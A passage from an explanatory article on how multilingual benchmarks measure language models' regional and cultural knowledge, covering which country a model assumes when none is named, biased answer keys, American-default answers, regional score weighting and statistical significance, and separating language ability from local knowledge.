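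The choice of countries affects the size of the gap as much as the choice of questions does. In Kawasaki's multiple-choice test, GPT-4o's gap was 0.11 between Spain and Mexico but more than three times as large between Spain and Chile. If BLEnD had paired Spain with Equatorial Guinea, or South Korea with Korean speakers in China, its gaps for Spanish and Korean might have been very different.

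## What happens when a question does not say which country it is about?

BLEnD's questions name their country, and the Spanish vocabulary tests specified which country the model should answer for. Many benchmark questions do not specify a country. If the answer depends on the place, whoever writes the answer key has to pick a country, and so does the model. The score then partly measures whether they picked the same one, but it does not show which country either picked.

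Suppose a test in Portuguese asks for the capital, the currency and the international telephone code without naming a country. One model can answer correctly for both Brazil and Portugal, but defaults to Brazil when no country is named. It answers Brasília, the real and +55, scoring 100% against an answer key for Brazil and 0% against one for Portugal. A second model can answer only for Portugal, and always does. It scores 100% against the key for Portugal, far above the first model, even though the first can answer correctly for twice as many countries.

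When the two countries' answers always differ, the score is roughly

S = k × c,

where k is the share of facts about the key's country that the model knows, and c is how often it assumes that country. A score of 40% could come from a model that always assumes the right country but knows only 40% of the facts, or from one that knows everything but assumes the right country only 40% of the time. The first model has to learn more. The second only needs to find out where the user lives.

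### A Portuguese test that leaves out Portugal

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents Tuguesice-PT, a real benchmark that works much like the invented one. Its 327 short questions are about Portugal but avoid mentioning it. Silva, Gomes and Branco (2026), in *CLARIN-PT-LDB*, give "What is the longest bridge?" as an example. They point out that a model asked "What is the capital?" in Portuguese could plausibly answer either Brasília or Lisbon.

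Each model answered the questions twice, once without context and once after being told to assume the context of Portuguese culture. The researchers did the same with 232 questions about Portugal that they made with BLEnD's method. Those questions already tend to name the country. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven models.

| Model | Tuguesice-PT, no instruction | Tuguesice-PT, told to assume Portugal | BLEnD-style, no instruction | BLEnD-style, told to assume Portugal |
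|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Sabiá 7B | 8.0 | 27.8 | 19.8 | 31.0 |

Gemini's score on Tuguesice-PT more than doubled. If its second score is a fair estimate of k, then c was about 0.46, so Gemini answered as if the question were about Portugal a little less than half the time. This is a rough estimate, because the instruction may have raised the score in other ways too.

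Gervásio is a version of Llama with extra training on European Portuguese. Without the instruction, it beat Llama by 14 points, which Branco and colleagues take as evidence that their test is good at telling specialised models from general ones. With the instruction, Llama did slightly better. The ranking of the smaller versions also reversed, though by very little. So the extra training seems to have made Gervásio more likely to answer as if a question were about Portugal, but not to have improved its knowledge of the country.

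Tuguesice-PT probably overstates how often models assume the wrong country. It asked annotators for questions whose answers differ in other Portuguese-speaking countries, ideally ones that ChatGPT and similar models get wrong. Annotators who followed this advice would have tended to keep questions on which chatbots assumed the wrong country.

A low score on such a test also may not be a failure. Brazil has about 20 times as many people as Portugal, so without other clues it is the better guess. The wording of some questions does offer a clue, because the guidelines required European Portuguese, in which a bus is an *autocarro* rather than the Brazilian *ônibus*. But "What is the capital?" reads the same in both countries. Suppose a Brazilian team wrote its own key for the same questions, and every answer differed. If a model gave one answer per question, its scores on the two keys could add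 up to at most 100%, and a model at that limit could improve on one key only by doing worse on the other.

### How an answer key picks a country

Someone writing an answer key may choose a country without noticing. ACVA, the set of machine-written statements about Arab culture that Keleg criticises, includes one about men and women sitting together in cafés, which the key marks as false. The statement refers to "the Arabic culture", which spans about 20 countries, so the reader has to decide which of them to think of. A model that answers "true" because people do this in Beirut and Tunis is marked wrong. Developers have used ACVA to measure how well their models suit Arab users, so a key like this could make the less accurate model look better.

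A multiple-choice test based on CIDAR, a collection of Arabic instructions and responses, has a similar problem. One question asks for men's clothing suitable for a family gathering. The options are casual trousers and a T-shirt, shorts and a polo shirt, a formal shirt and trousers, or a *jellabiya* and *ghutra* (a long robe and a headscarf). Only the robe and headscarf count as correct. That is a good answer in some Gulf countries, but many Egyptian or Lebanese men would choose the shirt and trousers. Another question asks what someone used for eating *kabsa*, a dish of rice and meat, and accepts "my hand" but not "a spoon".

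Keleg says that he cherry-picked these two questions, so they don't show how common the problem is. The CIDAR paper acknowledges that contributors' own views could have influenced the responses. Developers also train models on CIDAR, so a contributor's idea of what to wear can become a model's default as well as the answer a test marks as correct.

Keys can also go wrong when people label texts in dialects they don't speak. If researchers don't know which dialect a text is in, they commonly assign it to Arabic-speaking annotators at random. Suppose the annotators are split equally among five dialects, three of them label each text, and the majority decides. The chance that at least two of the three speak the text's dialect is

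3 × (1/5)² × (4/5) + (1/5)³ ≈ 0.10.

In this example, outsiders would decide the label of about nine texts in ten. More annotators would make the labels more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because outsiders tend to make similar mistakes, such as missing sarcasm. If they label an Egyptian joke as hate speech, a model that understands the joke and labels it correctly will lose a mark.

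### When a model has to choose

Models don't always pick a country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts in English and Chinese about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". None mentioned a country. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 responses and recorded whose rules each relied on. A second person checked 150 of them and agreed with 83% of the labels.

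Without added instructions, the four American models relied on a single country's rules in 37% of their responses, and the three Chinese models did so in 44%. The other responses mostly compared several countries or stayed general. When the researchers told the models to give only one answer, the figures rose to 76% and 72%. Under that instruction, 74.5% of responses to English prompts used American rules, and 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts used China's.

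Most benchmarks also require a single answer, so they probably make models commit to a country more often than the models would in ordinary use. A response that explains how the rules vary by country would be useful to many people, but it may not match any option in a multiple-choice test.

The audit also found that at most about 1% of responses to Chinese prompts relied on the rules of a single country other than China or the United States, whatever the instruction. Responses therefore almost never relied on Singapore's rules alone, although many Singaporeans speak Chinese. Someone in Singapore who asked about pensions in Chinese without saying where they lived would probably get a general answer or one about China.

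### The pull towards American answers

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, studied these defaults in more languages with a benchmark called LocQA. It has 44 questions, such as "What is the legal drinking age?" and "What is the national emergency phone number?", in 12 languages. Annotators recorded answers to each question for 49 locales, which makes 2,156 items, but each model gets each question only once per language. The researchers put the questions to 32 models without any instructions and used another model to identify which recorded answers each response gave. People agreed with 92% of its judgements in a sample of 80.

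To measure the pull towards the United States, they calculated

B_US = P_obs − P_exp

for each language. P_obs is the share of questions to which the model's response included the American answer. P_exp is the share that would match anyway if the model gave the answer for a randomly chosen locale that uses the language. For example, the data give 21 as the drinking age in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that answers 21 in Indonesian may simply be right about Indonesia.

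Across the 11 languages other than English, the models gave American answers to 50% of questions on average, compared with an expected 26%. B_US was therefore 0.24. It ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

Many of these answers were less harmful than readers might infer from the figure. In 17.5% of responses, models gave a correct local answer and added the American one. Asked in Korean for "my" telephone code, for instance, one model listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. In another 8.7%, the answer was right for the United States and for some places that use the language, but not for others. An answer of 911 to a Spanish question about the emergency number, for example, is correct for Mexico but not for Spain. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one, as when a model, asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave a date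 in 1787.

The way LocQA scores answers that list several countries may also inflate the result. P_exp assumes that a model answers for one place, but the observed share counts the American answer even if it is one of several. A model that listed ten countries' telephone codes would appear to favour all ten. Repeating the calculation for another country, such as Japan, would help show how much of the apparent preference is specific to the United States.

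This also complicates what LocQA found about instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. In every model family it compared, the tuned version favoured American answers more strongly than the base version, which has mainly learned to continue a text. LocQA suggests that tuned models try to be helpful by offering more answers, and tend to choose the United States as the extra example. The rise in the number of answers correlated at 0.95 with the rise in B_US, which supports this explanation but would also be expected if longer lists raised the score automatically.

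### Which country models favour within a language

LocQA also measures which places a model favours among those that share a language. For each locale *c*, the researchers calculated

B_R(c) = P_obs(c) / P_exp(c).

P_obs(c) is the locale's share of all matches between the model's responses and the recorded answers. P_exp(c) is the share the locale would have if the model chose among the locales at random. Suppose Brazil and Portugal have different answers to every question, and a model gives Brazil's answer 30 times and Portugal's 10 times. Each country's expected share is 0.5, so Brazil scores 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5 and Portugal scores 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. A score above 1 means the model's responses match that locale's answers more often than they would if it chose at random.

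In Spanish, models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador came up less often than expected. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In English, they favoured the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia.

The number of speakers in each place partly predicts these preferences. Average scores correlated at 0.64 with the logarithm of that number, and a place with ten times as many speakers as another scored about 0.19 higher. This relationship accounts for only 41% of the variation, so Mor-Lan and colleagues go too far in concluding that models act as "demographic probability engines". The Democratic Republic of the Congo has more French speakers than any country except France, yet models neglected it. Colombia has slightly more people than Spain or Argentina,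 but the researchers don't name it among the favoured countries. The amount of online text from each country may also matter, as it seemed to in the tests of Spanish vocabulary.

The translations could also have strengthened the link with population. When the wording of a question differed between dialects and no version was more official, translators had to use the one from the most populous country. That wording could have led a model to answer for that country. This probably affected few questions, because the researchers chose ones that were easy to translate.

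Instruction tuning tended to make models treat places that share a language more evenly. This may also be because tuned models list more answers, but the correlation here was only 0.47 and could be due to chance. A tuned model may therefore be more likely to mention Bolivia in a Spanish answer and also more likely to mention the United States.

### Asking a model to choose a place

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, used more open questions, such as "What values shape family life?" Their dataset, CROQ, has 1,320 questions in each of 24 languages. Each prompt leaves the place unspecified and tells the model to choose one and answer briefly. Another model then identified the places in each answer.

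Between 43% (Command R) and 78% (GPT-4o mini) of answers named a country where the language of the prompt is official. This shows that language strongly affects which country a model chooses, but it can't show whether a model treats speakers of one language equally. An answer in Spanish counts the same whether it is about Mexico or Honduras, so a model that chose Mexico for every Spanish prompt would score 100% on them.

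The appendix gives separate counts for 12 countries, so a partial breakdown is possible. The table compares four countries' shares of these answers with their shares of each language's speakers, estimated from CROQ's speaker totals and the countries' populations.

| Language | Country | Share of answers about countries where the language is official | Approximate share of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
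| Portuguese | Brazil | 80% | 80% |
| French | France | 78% | 20% |
| Spanish | Mexico | 41% | 25% |
| Arabic | Egypt | 22% | 33% |

These shares are approximate because some answers name several countries. Population could explain Brazil's share but not France's, since most French speakers live outside France, yet nearly four in five of the French answers were about it. The appendix has no counts for Spain, Peru or most Arab countries, though the researchers mention that Spain and Peru often came up in Spanish, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in Arabic.

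CROQ and LocQA also differ on the effect of instruction tuning. In CROQ, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight base models with their tuned versions in English and wrote that tuning sharply increased references to Japan and the United States in every model family. Their counts show that references to Japan rose in all eight pairs, but references to the United States rose in four and fell in four. The base models also needed a different prompt with worked examples, so tuning may not be the only cause of these changes. LocQA's finding that tuning makes models favor the United States more may therefore depend on its factual questions and how it counts lists.

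Both benchmarks ask about things that obviously vary from place to place, but the language of a question can also influence answers to requests for general advice. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 questions based on real conversations with chatbots, on topics such as sleeping better or preparing for a job interview. They asked five models these questions in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese, then translated the responses into English. A judging model assigned each response to one of six cultures, usually the one associated with the original language.

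The experiment's judge had no option for responses that reflected no particular culture, so it had to assign even generic advice to one. The translations may also have kept clues such as currencies, and not all the questions were neutral. One gives the price of a house in lakhs, a unit of 100,000 used in South Asia. The result still suggests that a user may get advice shaped by a culture they never mentioned. But the judge's categories were broad, with one for all of Africa and another for both Brazilian and Portuguese culture, so the experiment can't show which country's culture a model assumes.

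### Naming the country

The simplest remedy is to name the country in the question, as BLEnD does. But the test then doesn't measure how a model answers when a user leaves the country out. For example, a model could answer every question that names Spain correctly and still give the Mexican emergency number to someone in Madrid who doesn't name a country.

Branco and colleagues oppose naming the country. They argue that people don't add "in Spain" when they talk to a chatbot, and that a model's answers without this help show how well it suits a culture. They are right that the two kinds of question measure different things. But a low score without a country doesn't show that a model lacks cultural knowledge, since Gemini's score rose from 36% to 78% when the questions named the country.

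Naming the country may also change the answers in unwanted ways. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argin et al., 2025) compares English questions that give the cultural context with local-language questions that don't. Models were more accurate with the context, but their answers were also more stereotyped and more alike. Putting a single word from the relevant culture before the local-language question greatly reduced the gap in accuracy. A test could therefore include a natural clue, such as the name of a city, without naming the country, but it would then partly measure whether the model can use the clue.

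Even naming the country doesn't always prevent American answers. When Mor-Lan and colleagues added a label such as "Locale: Mexico" to their questions, the more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were American answers. The more accurate models may still have given fewer American answers overall. For example, if one model makes 30 mistakes and 20% are American answers, it gives six, while a better model that makes ten mistakes, 40% of them American answers, gives four.

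### Accepting several answers

Another remedy is to accept any answer that is correct for a relevant country. For *XLQA*, Roh, Ju and Lee extended 3,000 English questions to eight languages and had people check which ones have answers that vary by locale. With such labels, a benchmark can accept a single answer to an arithmetic question and several to a question about the voting age.

Accepting an answer that is correct for any country where the language is spoken is fairer to a model that gives a reasonable answer for a country the question's author didn't have in mind. But the score no longer shows whether the answer suits the person asking. A model that always answered for Mexico would get full marks in Spanish, and nobody would see that it had ignored Bolivia. A model could also score well by listing every plausible age from 16 to 21, so the marking would need to penalize wrong or unexplained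 answers.

Recording which country's answer the model gave, as LocQA does, is more informative than a score out of 100 because it shows how often the model gives each country's answer. Readers still have to decide what distribution would be fair. Weighting 20 Spanish-speaking countries equally would count Panama as much as Mexico, while weighting them by population would make Panama's answers rare.

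### Rewarding a request for clarification

Sometimes the best response is to ask where the user lives, but most answer keys would count this as wrong. In the study by Veselovsky and colleagues, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names when given no cultural context. In LocQA, 18.2% of responses contained none of the answers that the judging model checked for. Some of those were probably poor responses, but Mor-Lan and colleagues accept that giving no concrete answer can be legitimate when a question is ambiguous.

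A benchmark could give marks for asking which country a question is about, but it would also have to include questions that don't need clarification. Otherwise a model could get full marks by asking "Which country?" every time. If half the questions were about arithmetic, a model that did this would get only half the marks. The score would still not measure local knowledge, because a model can ask which country someone means and then get that country's law wrong. To test local knowledge as well, the benchmark would have to reply with a country and mark the model's next answer.

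Asking also burdens users. Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask for the location or state which places an answer covers, but they warn that frequent questions make a chatbot tiresome. The burden could be greatest for newcomers who don't yet know the local terms. Long comparisons of many countries are also hard to read. If someone asks for an emergency number, the model should list the likely numbers with their countries instead of asking first. Asking first makes more sense for a tax question, because the details differ more and the user usually has time.

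A benchmark can use more than one of these methods. Branco and colleagues' experiment shows the value of asking the same questions with and without naming a country. Repeating it for Brazil, Angola and Mozambique, each with its own answer key, would show what a model knows about each country and which one it assumes when the question names none.

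## How does an average score hide regional failures?

Separate answer keys for Brazil, Angola and Mozambique would give a model three Portuguese scores. Most benchmarks publish only one, which is a weighted average of the model's results for whichever regions the questions come from. For a language with *k* regions,

S = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₖAₖ,

where A₁ is the model's accuracy on the first region's questions, w₁ is that region's share of all the questions, and so on. The shares add up to 1.

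A region that supplies few of a benchmark's questions has little effect on the average score. Suppose 95% of the questions are about one country and a model gets 90% of them right, while the other 5% are about a second country and the model gets 30% right. The average score is 87%. If the model answered every question about the second country correctly, its score would rise by only 3.5 points.

Each region's share of the questions usually depends on how easy they were to collect. INCLUDE-2.0 has about 25 times as many Arabic questions from Jordan as from Morocco, presumably because Jordanian exams were easier to find, even though Morocco has about three times as many people. Pooling just these two sets would give Jordan 96% of the weight in the average score.

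### Choosing the weights

Benchmark makers don't have to accept these shares. They can calculate each region's accuracy separately and combine the results with weights of their own.

A macro-average gives each region equal weight, regardless of population. In a macro-average of the five regions in *RegioZH*, Singapore's roughly three million ethnic Chinese residents count as much as the Mainland's 1.4 billion people. The result also depends on how the regions are divided, since splitting the Mainland into north and south would raise its combined weight from a fifth to a third.

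Weighting by the number of speakers counts every person equally. It is the natural choice for estimating how well a model would serve a random speaker, but a model can fail a small community with almost no effect on its score.

A third option is to report only the worst region's score, which gives priority to the people the model serves least well but ignores everyone else. A model that scores 58% in all five regions would rank above one that scores 57% in one region and 90% in the other four, though few people would prefer the first model.

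Which of these is right depends on who should count, and that isn't a statistical question. The choice can change which model ranks first.

### Two models and two rankings

The table shows DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.1, the two models with the highest averages on *RegioZH*, with their accuracy in per cent.

| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 80.8 | 61.5 |
| Taiwan | 81.9 | 77.6 |
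| Malaysia | 73.6 | 71.9 |
| Mainland China | 78.8 | 81.0 |
| Singapore | 42.7 | 57.7 |
| **Equal weights** | 71.6 | 69.9 |
| **Weighted by population** | 78.8 | 80.8 |
| **Worst region** | 42.7 | 57.7 |

With equal weights, DeepSeek's narrow lead hides a 19.3-point advantage in Hong Kong and a 15.0-point deficit in Singapore, which largely cancel out.

The population weights are approximate and count everyone in Mainland China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, but only the ethnic Chinese populations of Singapore and Malaysia. The Mainland gets about 97% of the weight, so the other four regions barely affect the weighted average. GPT-5.1 comes first because it scored 2.2 points higher on the Mainland. It also scored higher in Singapore, the worst region for both models.

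### How many questions a region needs

Some of these differences could be due to chance, since another set of questions from the same region would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies for this reason. For a region with accuracy A and *n* questions,

SE = √(A(1 − A) / n).

*RegioZH* has about 520 questions for each region. At an accuracy of 60%, a score on 520 questions has a standard error of 2.1 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 3.0 points. Two regions' scores therefore have to differ by about 6 points (1.96 standard errors) for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. If the model were equally accurate on both regions, a difference that large would occur only about one time in 20.

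The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of questions. Its last column gives the true gap that a test would have an 80% chance of detecting. This gap is larger because chance can also make the measured gap smaller than the true one. If the true gap were exactly 6 points, a test with 520 questions per region would miss it about half the time.

| Questions per region | Standard error | Observed gap needed | True gap detected 80% of the time |
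|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.9 | 25 | 35 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 14 | 19 |
| 520 | 2.1 | 6 | 8.5 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 3 | 4.3 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions. INCLUDE-2.0 has 18 Arabic questions from Kuwait, so a model that would get 60% on a very large Kuwaiti exam could easily score from 37% to 83% on them. Testing more models wouldn't help much, because they would all answer the same questions.

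Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula treats the questions as independent. Three people wrote each region's questions for *RegioZH*, and one person's questions may resemble each other, for example by drawing on the same kind of slang. The usual correction multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions per writer and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on the same writer's questions. With 173 questions per writer and a correlation of only 0.01, two regions would have to differ by about 10 points instead of 6.

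By the simpler formula, DeepSeek's lead with equal weights is 1.6 points before rounding, with a margin of error of 2.4, and GPT-5.1's lead with population weights is 2.0 points, with a margin of nearly 5. Either lead could be due to chance. The differences in Hong Kong and Singapore almost certainly aren't, because they exceed their margins of 5 to 6 points. The averages therefore hide the two clearest differences between the models and give a ranking that the data can't support. Both models answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question could give smaller margins.

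### False findings in small samples

Publishing a score for every region, however, can make chance differences look real. Five regions make ten pairs, and 20 Spanish-speaking countries make 190. Even if a model understood all 20 countries equally well, about nine or ten of those pairs would differ significantly at the 95% level.

The highest and lowest regional scores are the most misleading. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% in each of the 20 countries and a test has 30 questions for each. On average, chance alone would put the best and worst countries about 33 points apart, and the worst would score about 43%. If that country were Honduras, readers might look for reasons the model fails Hondurans, even though it is equally accurate for every country. Reporting only the worst region makes this mistake more likely, because the lowest score tends to fall with more regions and smaller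 samples.

In *RegioZH*, for example, SeaLLMs did slightly worse on the Hong Kong questions when these were converted to simplified characters, and the 95% interval for the effect excluded zero before correction. *RegioZH* tested the conversion in all five regions, however, and the effect was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 190 pairs and 30 questions per country, two countries would have to differ by about 46 points to pass. This prevents most false findings but would also miss almost every real gap. *RegioZH* uses the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false results among those reported as significant. A researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the p-value at each position *i* with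 0.05 × *i*/*m*. The last p-value that is no larger than its limit counts as significant, along with all those before it.

Another approach is partial pooling, which moves each region's score towards the average for the language, with small samples moving furthest:

estimate = λAᵣ + (1 − λ)Ā, where λ = τ² / (τ² + SE²).

Aᵣ is the region's own score, Ā is the average, and τ is how much true accuracy typically varies between regions. Suppose the average is 60%, τ is 10 points and a model scores 30% on Honduras. With 30 questions, λ, the weight on Honduras's own score, is about 0.56, and the model's estimated true accuracy there is 43%. With 520 questions, λ is about 0.96 and the estimate is 31%.

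Pooling makes a lucky or unlucky sample less likely to produce an extreme score, but it also moderates the score when a small sample reflects a real failure. If the model can really answer only 30% of questions about Honduras, an estimate of 43% hides part of the problem, so a benchmark that pools should also publish the original score and its margin of error. Pooling Honduras with its neighbours instead of all Spanish-speaking countries may work better, but neighbours can differ too. Mexico and Central America, for example, use different words for a bus. Finding out what a model knows about Honduras would require more questions about Honduras.

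### What AI companies publish

AI companies often average scores over many languages as well as regions. A Hacker News commenter listed Claude Mythos 5's multilingual scores from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) as 93.2% on Global-MMLU, 90.5% on INCLUDE (the predecessor of INCLUDE-2.0) and 92.9% on MILU, a test in 11 languages used in India. Each is a single figure for the whole benchmark, with no separate results for countries that share a language.

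An average over many languages barely changes when a model fails in one region. For example, a benchmark might cover 42 languages, as Global-MMLU does, with equal weight for each language and for each of five regions within one of them. If a model's accuracy in one of those regions fell by 30 points, the overall score would fall by 30 / (42 × 5), or about 0.14 points, which would take a score of 93.2% to 93.1%.

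Reporting by other companies varies widely. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, checked the reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. They gave each release a point for each of five things:

- stating which languages the training data contained
- reporting any multilingual benchmark
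- listing the languages tested
- naming a method for detecting contamination, which means that a model has already seen the test questions in training
- reporting what that method found

Eight of the 23 releases reported no multilingual benchmark. The 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 2.47 points out of five, and the eight closed ones averaged 0.75. Only one of the closed releases listed the languages tested.

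Uppadhyay and colleagues name OpenAI's GPT among the releases with sparse multilingual evidence. Only three releases reported checking for contamination. Two of them were downloadable models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma, but both used methods designed for English benchmarks.

None of the five points concerns regions within a language. A company could earn all five and still publish one score for Spanish, so the check can't show how many companies, if any, report separate scores for Mexico and Spain.

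### An audit of 51 benchmarks

The check of model releases was part of a wider audit of the benchmarks. Uppadhyay and colleagues collected 51 multilingual benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to record from the papers each dataset's languages, whether its content was translated, whether native speakers had annotated it, and whether it reflected the culture of the language's speakers. People then checked these records against the papers.

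The benchmarks covered 219 languages, but the 160 with the least data and research typically had tests for only one to three types of task, such as answering questions or solving maths problems. The ten with the most had tests for a median of 14. By the paper's own count, 48 of the 219 languages (22%) appeared in only one dataset, although its summary gives the figure as 36%. Only eight of the 51 benchmarks described their annotators' backgrounds, such as where they came from, so for most of the others it would be hard to find out whether Spanish-speaking annotators were from Madrid or Lima.

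Some of the audit's own figures depend heavily on how datasets are weighted. Translations from English make up 35% of the datasets if each dataset counts once, but 56% if each counts once for every language it covers, because translated datasets tend to cover more languages. The first figure describes what researchers build, and the second is closer to what speakers of a typical language get.

The contamination results show the effect more clearly. The researchers had a model write nine paraphrases of each question and tested whether seven other models did suspiciously better on the original wording. The test flagged 4.6% of the combinations of model and language overall, but 67.9% for PAWS-X, a test of recognising paraphrases, and 45.5% for the maths test MGSM. The overall rate is low because more than half of the combinations come from FLORES, a translation benchmark that covers about 200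 languages and has a rate of 1.2%. Giving the nine benchmarks equal weight would raise the overall rate to 16%.

The threshold for flagging a combination was 5%, so chance alone could explain an overall rate of 4.6%, but not plausibly the rates for PAWS-X and MGSM. Anyone who looked only at the overall rate might conclude that there was no problem.

The audit is a limited guide to regional gaps, mainly because Uppadhyay and colleagues analysed datasets by language, not by country. Spanish, Arabic and Chinese are among the best-covered languages, with at least 19 datasets each, but an Arabic dataset written entirely in Jordan adds as much to that count as one with questions from eight countries. Also, 15 of the 51 benchmarks are specifically for Indian languages, and BLEnD isn't included.

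### When a single number is enough

People who choose or track models can reasonably say they need a single number. Nobody can study a table of 20 countries for every new model, and an average has a smaller margin of error than the regional scores behind it. For *RegioZH*, the standard error is about 0.9 points for a model's five-region average and about 2 for a single region.

A single Spanish score loses little information on questions with the same answer everywhere, such as sums, unless the wording favours one variety of Spanish. A single score is also enough to rank two models when one is better in every region. DeepSeek beat Qwen3 in all five of *RegioZH*'s regions, so it would rank higher however the regions were weighted. In 32 of the 55 possible pairs of the 11 models, one model leads in all five regions, though some of the leads are small enough to be chance. In the other 23 pairs,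 including DeepSeek and GPT-5.1, the order depends on how the regions are weighted.

An average can still help someone choose between such models if it weights each region by its share of their users. For a company with customers only in Hong Kong and Singapore, DeepSeek would give more correct answers than GPT-5.1 if over 44% of the questions came from Hong Kong, assuming the questions resembled those in *RegioZH*. But the regional scores suggest that the company would do better to use DeepSeek in Hong Kong and GPT-5.1 in Singapore. With half the questions from each place, this would score about 69%, compared with 62% for DeepSeek alone and 60% for GPT-5.1 alone. The same applies across languages, since the best model in INCLUDE-2.0 varies by language.

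A benchmark can track a model over time only if its questions and regional weights stay the same. Suppose a Chinese benchmark takes 90% of its questions from the Mainland and 10% from Singapore, and DeepSeek scores 75%. If a new edition takes half from each, the score falls to 61% even though the model hasn't changed.

Even with fixed weights, a steady average can hide a change that matters to users. When *RegioZH* gave Ministral the step-by-step prompt, the model's five-region average fell by only 1.1 points, from 48.8% to 47.7%, but its accuracy dropped sharply on Malaysia and Singapore and presumably improved elsewhere. A developer who watched only the average would probably have dismissed the change as noise.

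## Does a wrong answer show weak language or missing local knowledge?

A separate score for each region can show where a model does badly, but not why. If a model gets a Chinese question about Singapore's schools wrong, it may have misread the Chinese, or it may not know how the schools work. More Chinese text of almost any kind might help a model that reads Chinese badly, but a model that lacks the facts needs material about Singapore.

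### Crossing language with country

One way to separate the two causes is to ask about each country in more than one language. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, did this with BLEnD's questions about everyday life. For example, they asked at what age children start preschool in the United States and in China, and put both questions in English and in Chinese. Here are the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, on 500 questions of each kind:

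| | About the United States | About China |
|---|---|---|
| Asked in English | 83 | 70 |
| Asked in Chinese | 82 | 76 |

Claude scored only one point lower when the questions about the United States were in Chinese, so it had little trouble reading the language. Even in English, it scored 13 points lower on questions about China than on questions about the United States, which suggests that it knew less about China or that those questions were harder.

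If only language ability mattered, switching from English to Chinese would have the same effect in both columns. Instead it cost one point on the American questions and added six on the Chinese ones. The difference between these effects is

(76 − 70) − (82 − 83) = 7.

This seven-point difference depends on the combination of language and country. For one model, a difference of that size is only slightly larger than chance could explain, but other models showed a similar pattern. Across eight models, scores on questions about China were 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English, and scores on questions about Indonesia were 15.7 points higher in Indonesian than in English. Scores on questions about Iran were about one point lower in Persian, perhaps because some of the models were trained on very little Persian.

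Ying and colleagues used one country for each language, with Spain standing for all Spanish speakers, so their results can't show whether a model understands one country better than another that shares its language. Adding Singapore would allow that comparison for Chinese. A low score on Singapore in both English and Chinese would suggest that the model knows little about the country. If the score were low only in Chinese, and the model answered questions about China well in Chinese, the more likely cause would be difficulty with the Chinese that Singaporeans use.

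The method also doesn't work everywhere. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) covers ten countries and varies the language of a prompt separately from the country it names. It couldn't vary the language for Nigeria, because English was both the local language and the comparison language in the study.

### INCLUDE-2.0

Romanou and colleagues applied the same idea on a much larger scale in INCLUDE-2.0, released in November 2026. GPT-5.5 translated the questions for all 127 language-country pairs into English. Each question appears only in its original language and in English, so there are no questions about Peru in Arabic, for example. The prompt also names the country the question comes from.

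The researchers mainly report in-language accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly in their original language, macro-averaged across languages. The table shows how four leading commercial models did on region-anchored questions, whose answers are widely documented, and region-embedded questions, whose answers appear mainly in local sources.

| Model | Anchored, original language | Embedded, original language | Anchored, English | Embedded, English |
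|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 75.2% | 81.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1% | 72.5% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 67.0% | 82.2% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.4% | 62.5% | 80.4% | 55.7% |

The models probably lack many local facts. In the original language, accuracy averaged 14.5 points lower on embedded questions than on anchored ones. Weak language is a poor explanation for this gap, because the models read both types in the same languages. If weak language were the main cause, asking in English should have narrowed the gap, but the gap grew to 20.9 points.

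Translation may explain some of the increase in English. A question about a village dance can lose its most useful clue when the dance's name is translated into a vague English phrase. The 19 open-weight models had almost the same average drop in the original languages, at 14.4 points. The weakest of them dropped only about four to six points, but they were already close to the 25% expected from guessing and could not drop much further.

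### Right in both languages, one or neither

Each question has two versions, so a model can get it right in both languages, in English only, in the original language only, or in neither. The table shows the percentage of questions with each outcome, excluding region-agnostic questions, and the percentages expected from random guessing.

| | Both | English only | Original only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
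| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65 | 4 | 14 | 17 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 53 | 8 | 12 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 20 | 24 | 13 | 43 |
| Random guessing | 6 | 19 | 19 | 56 |

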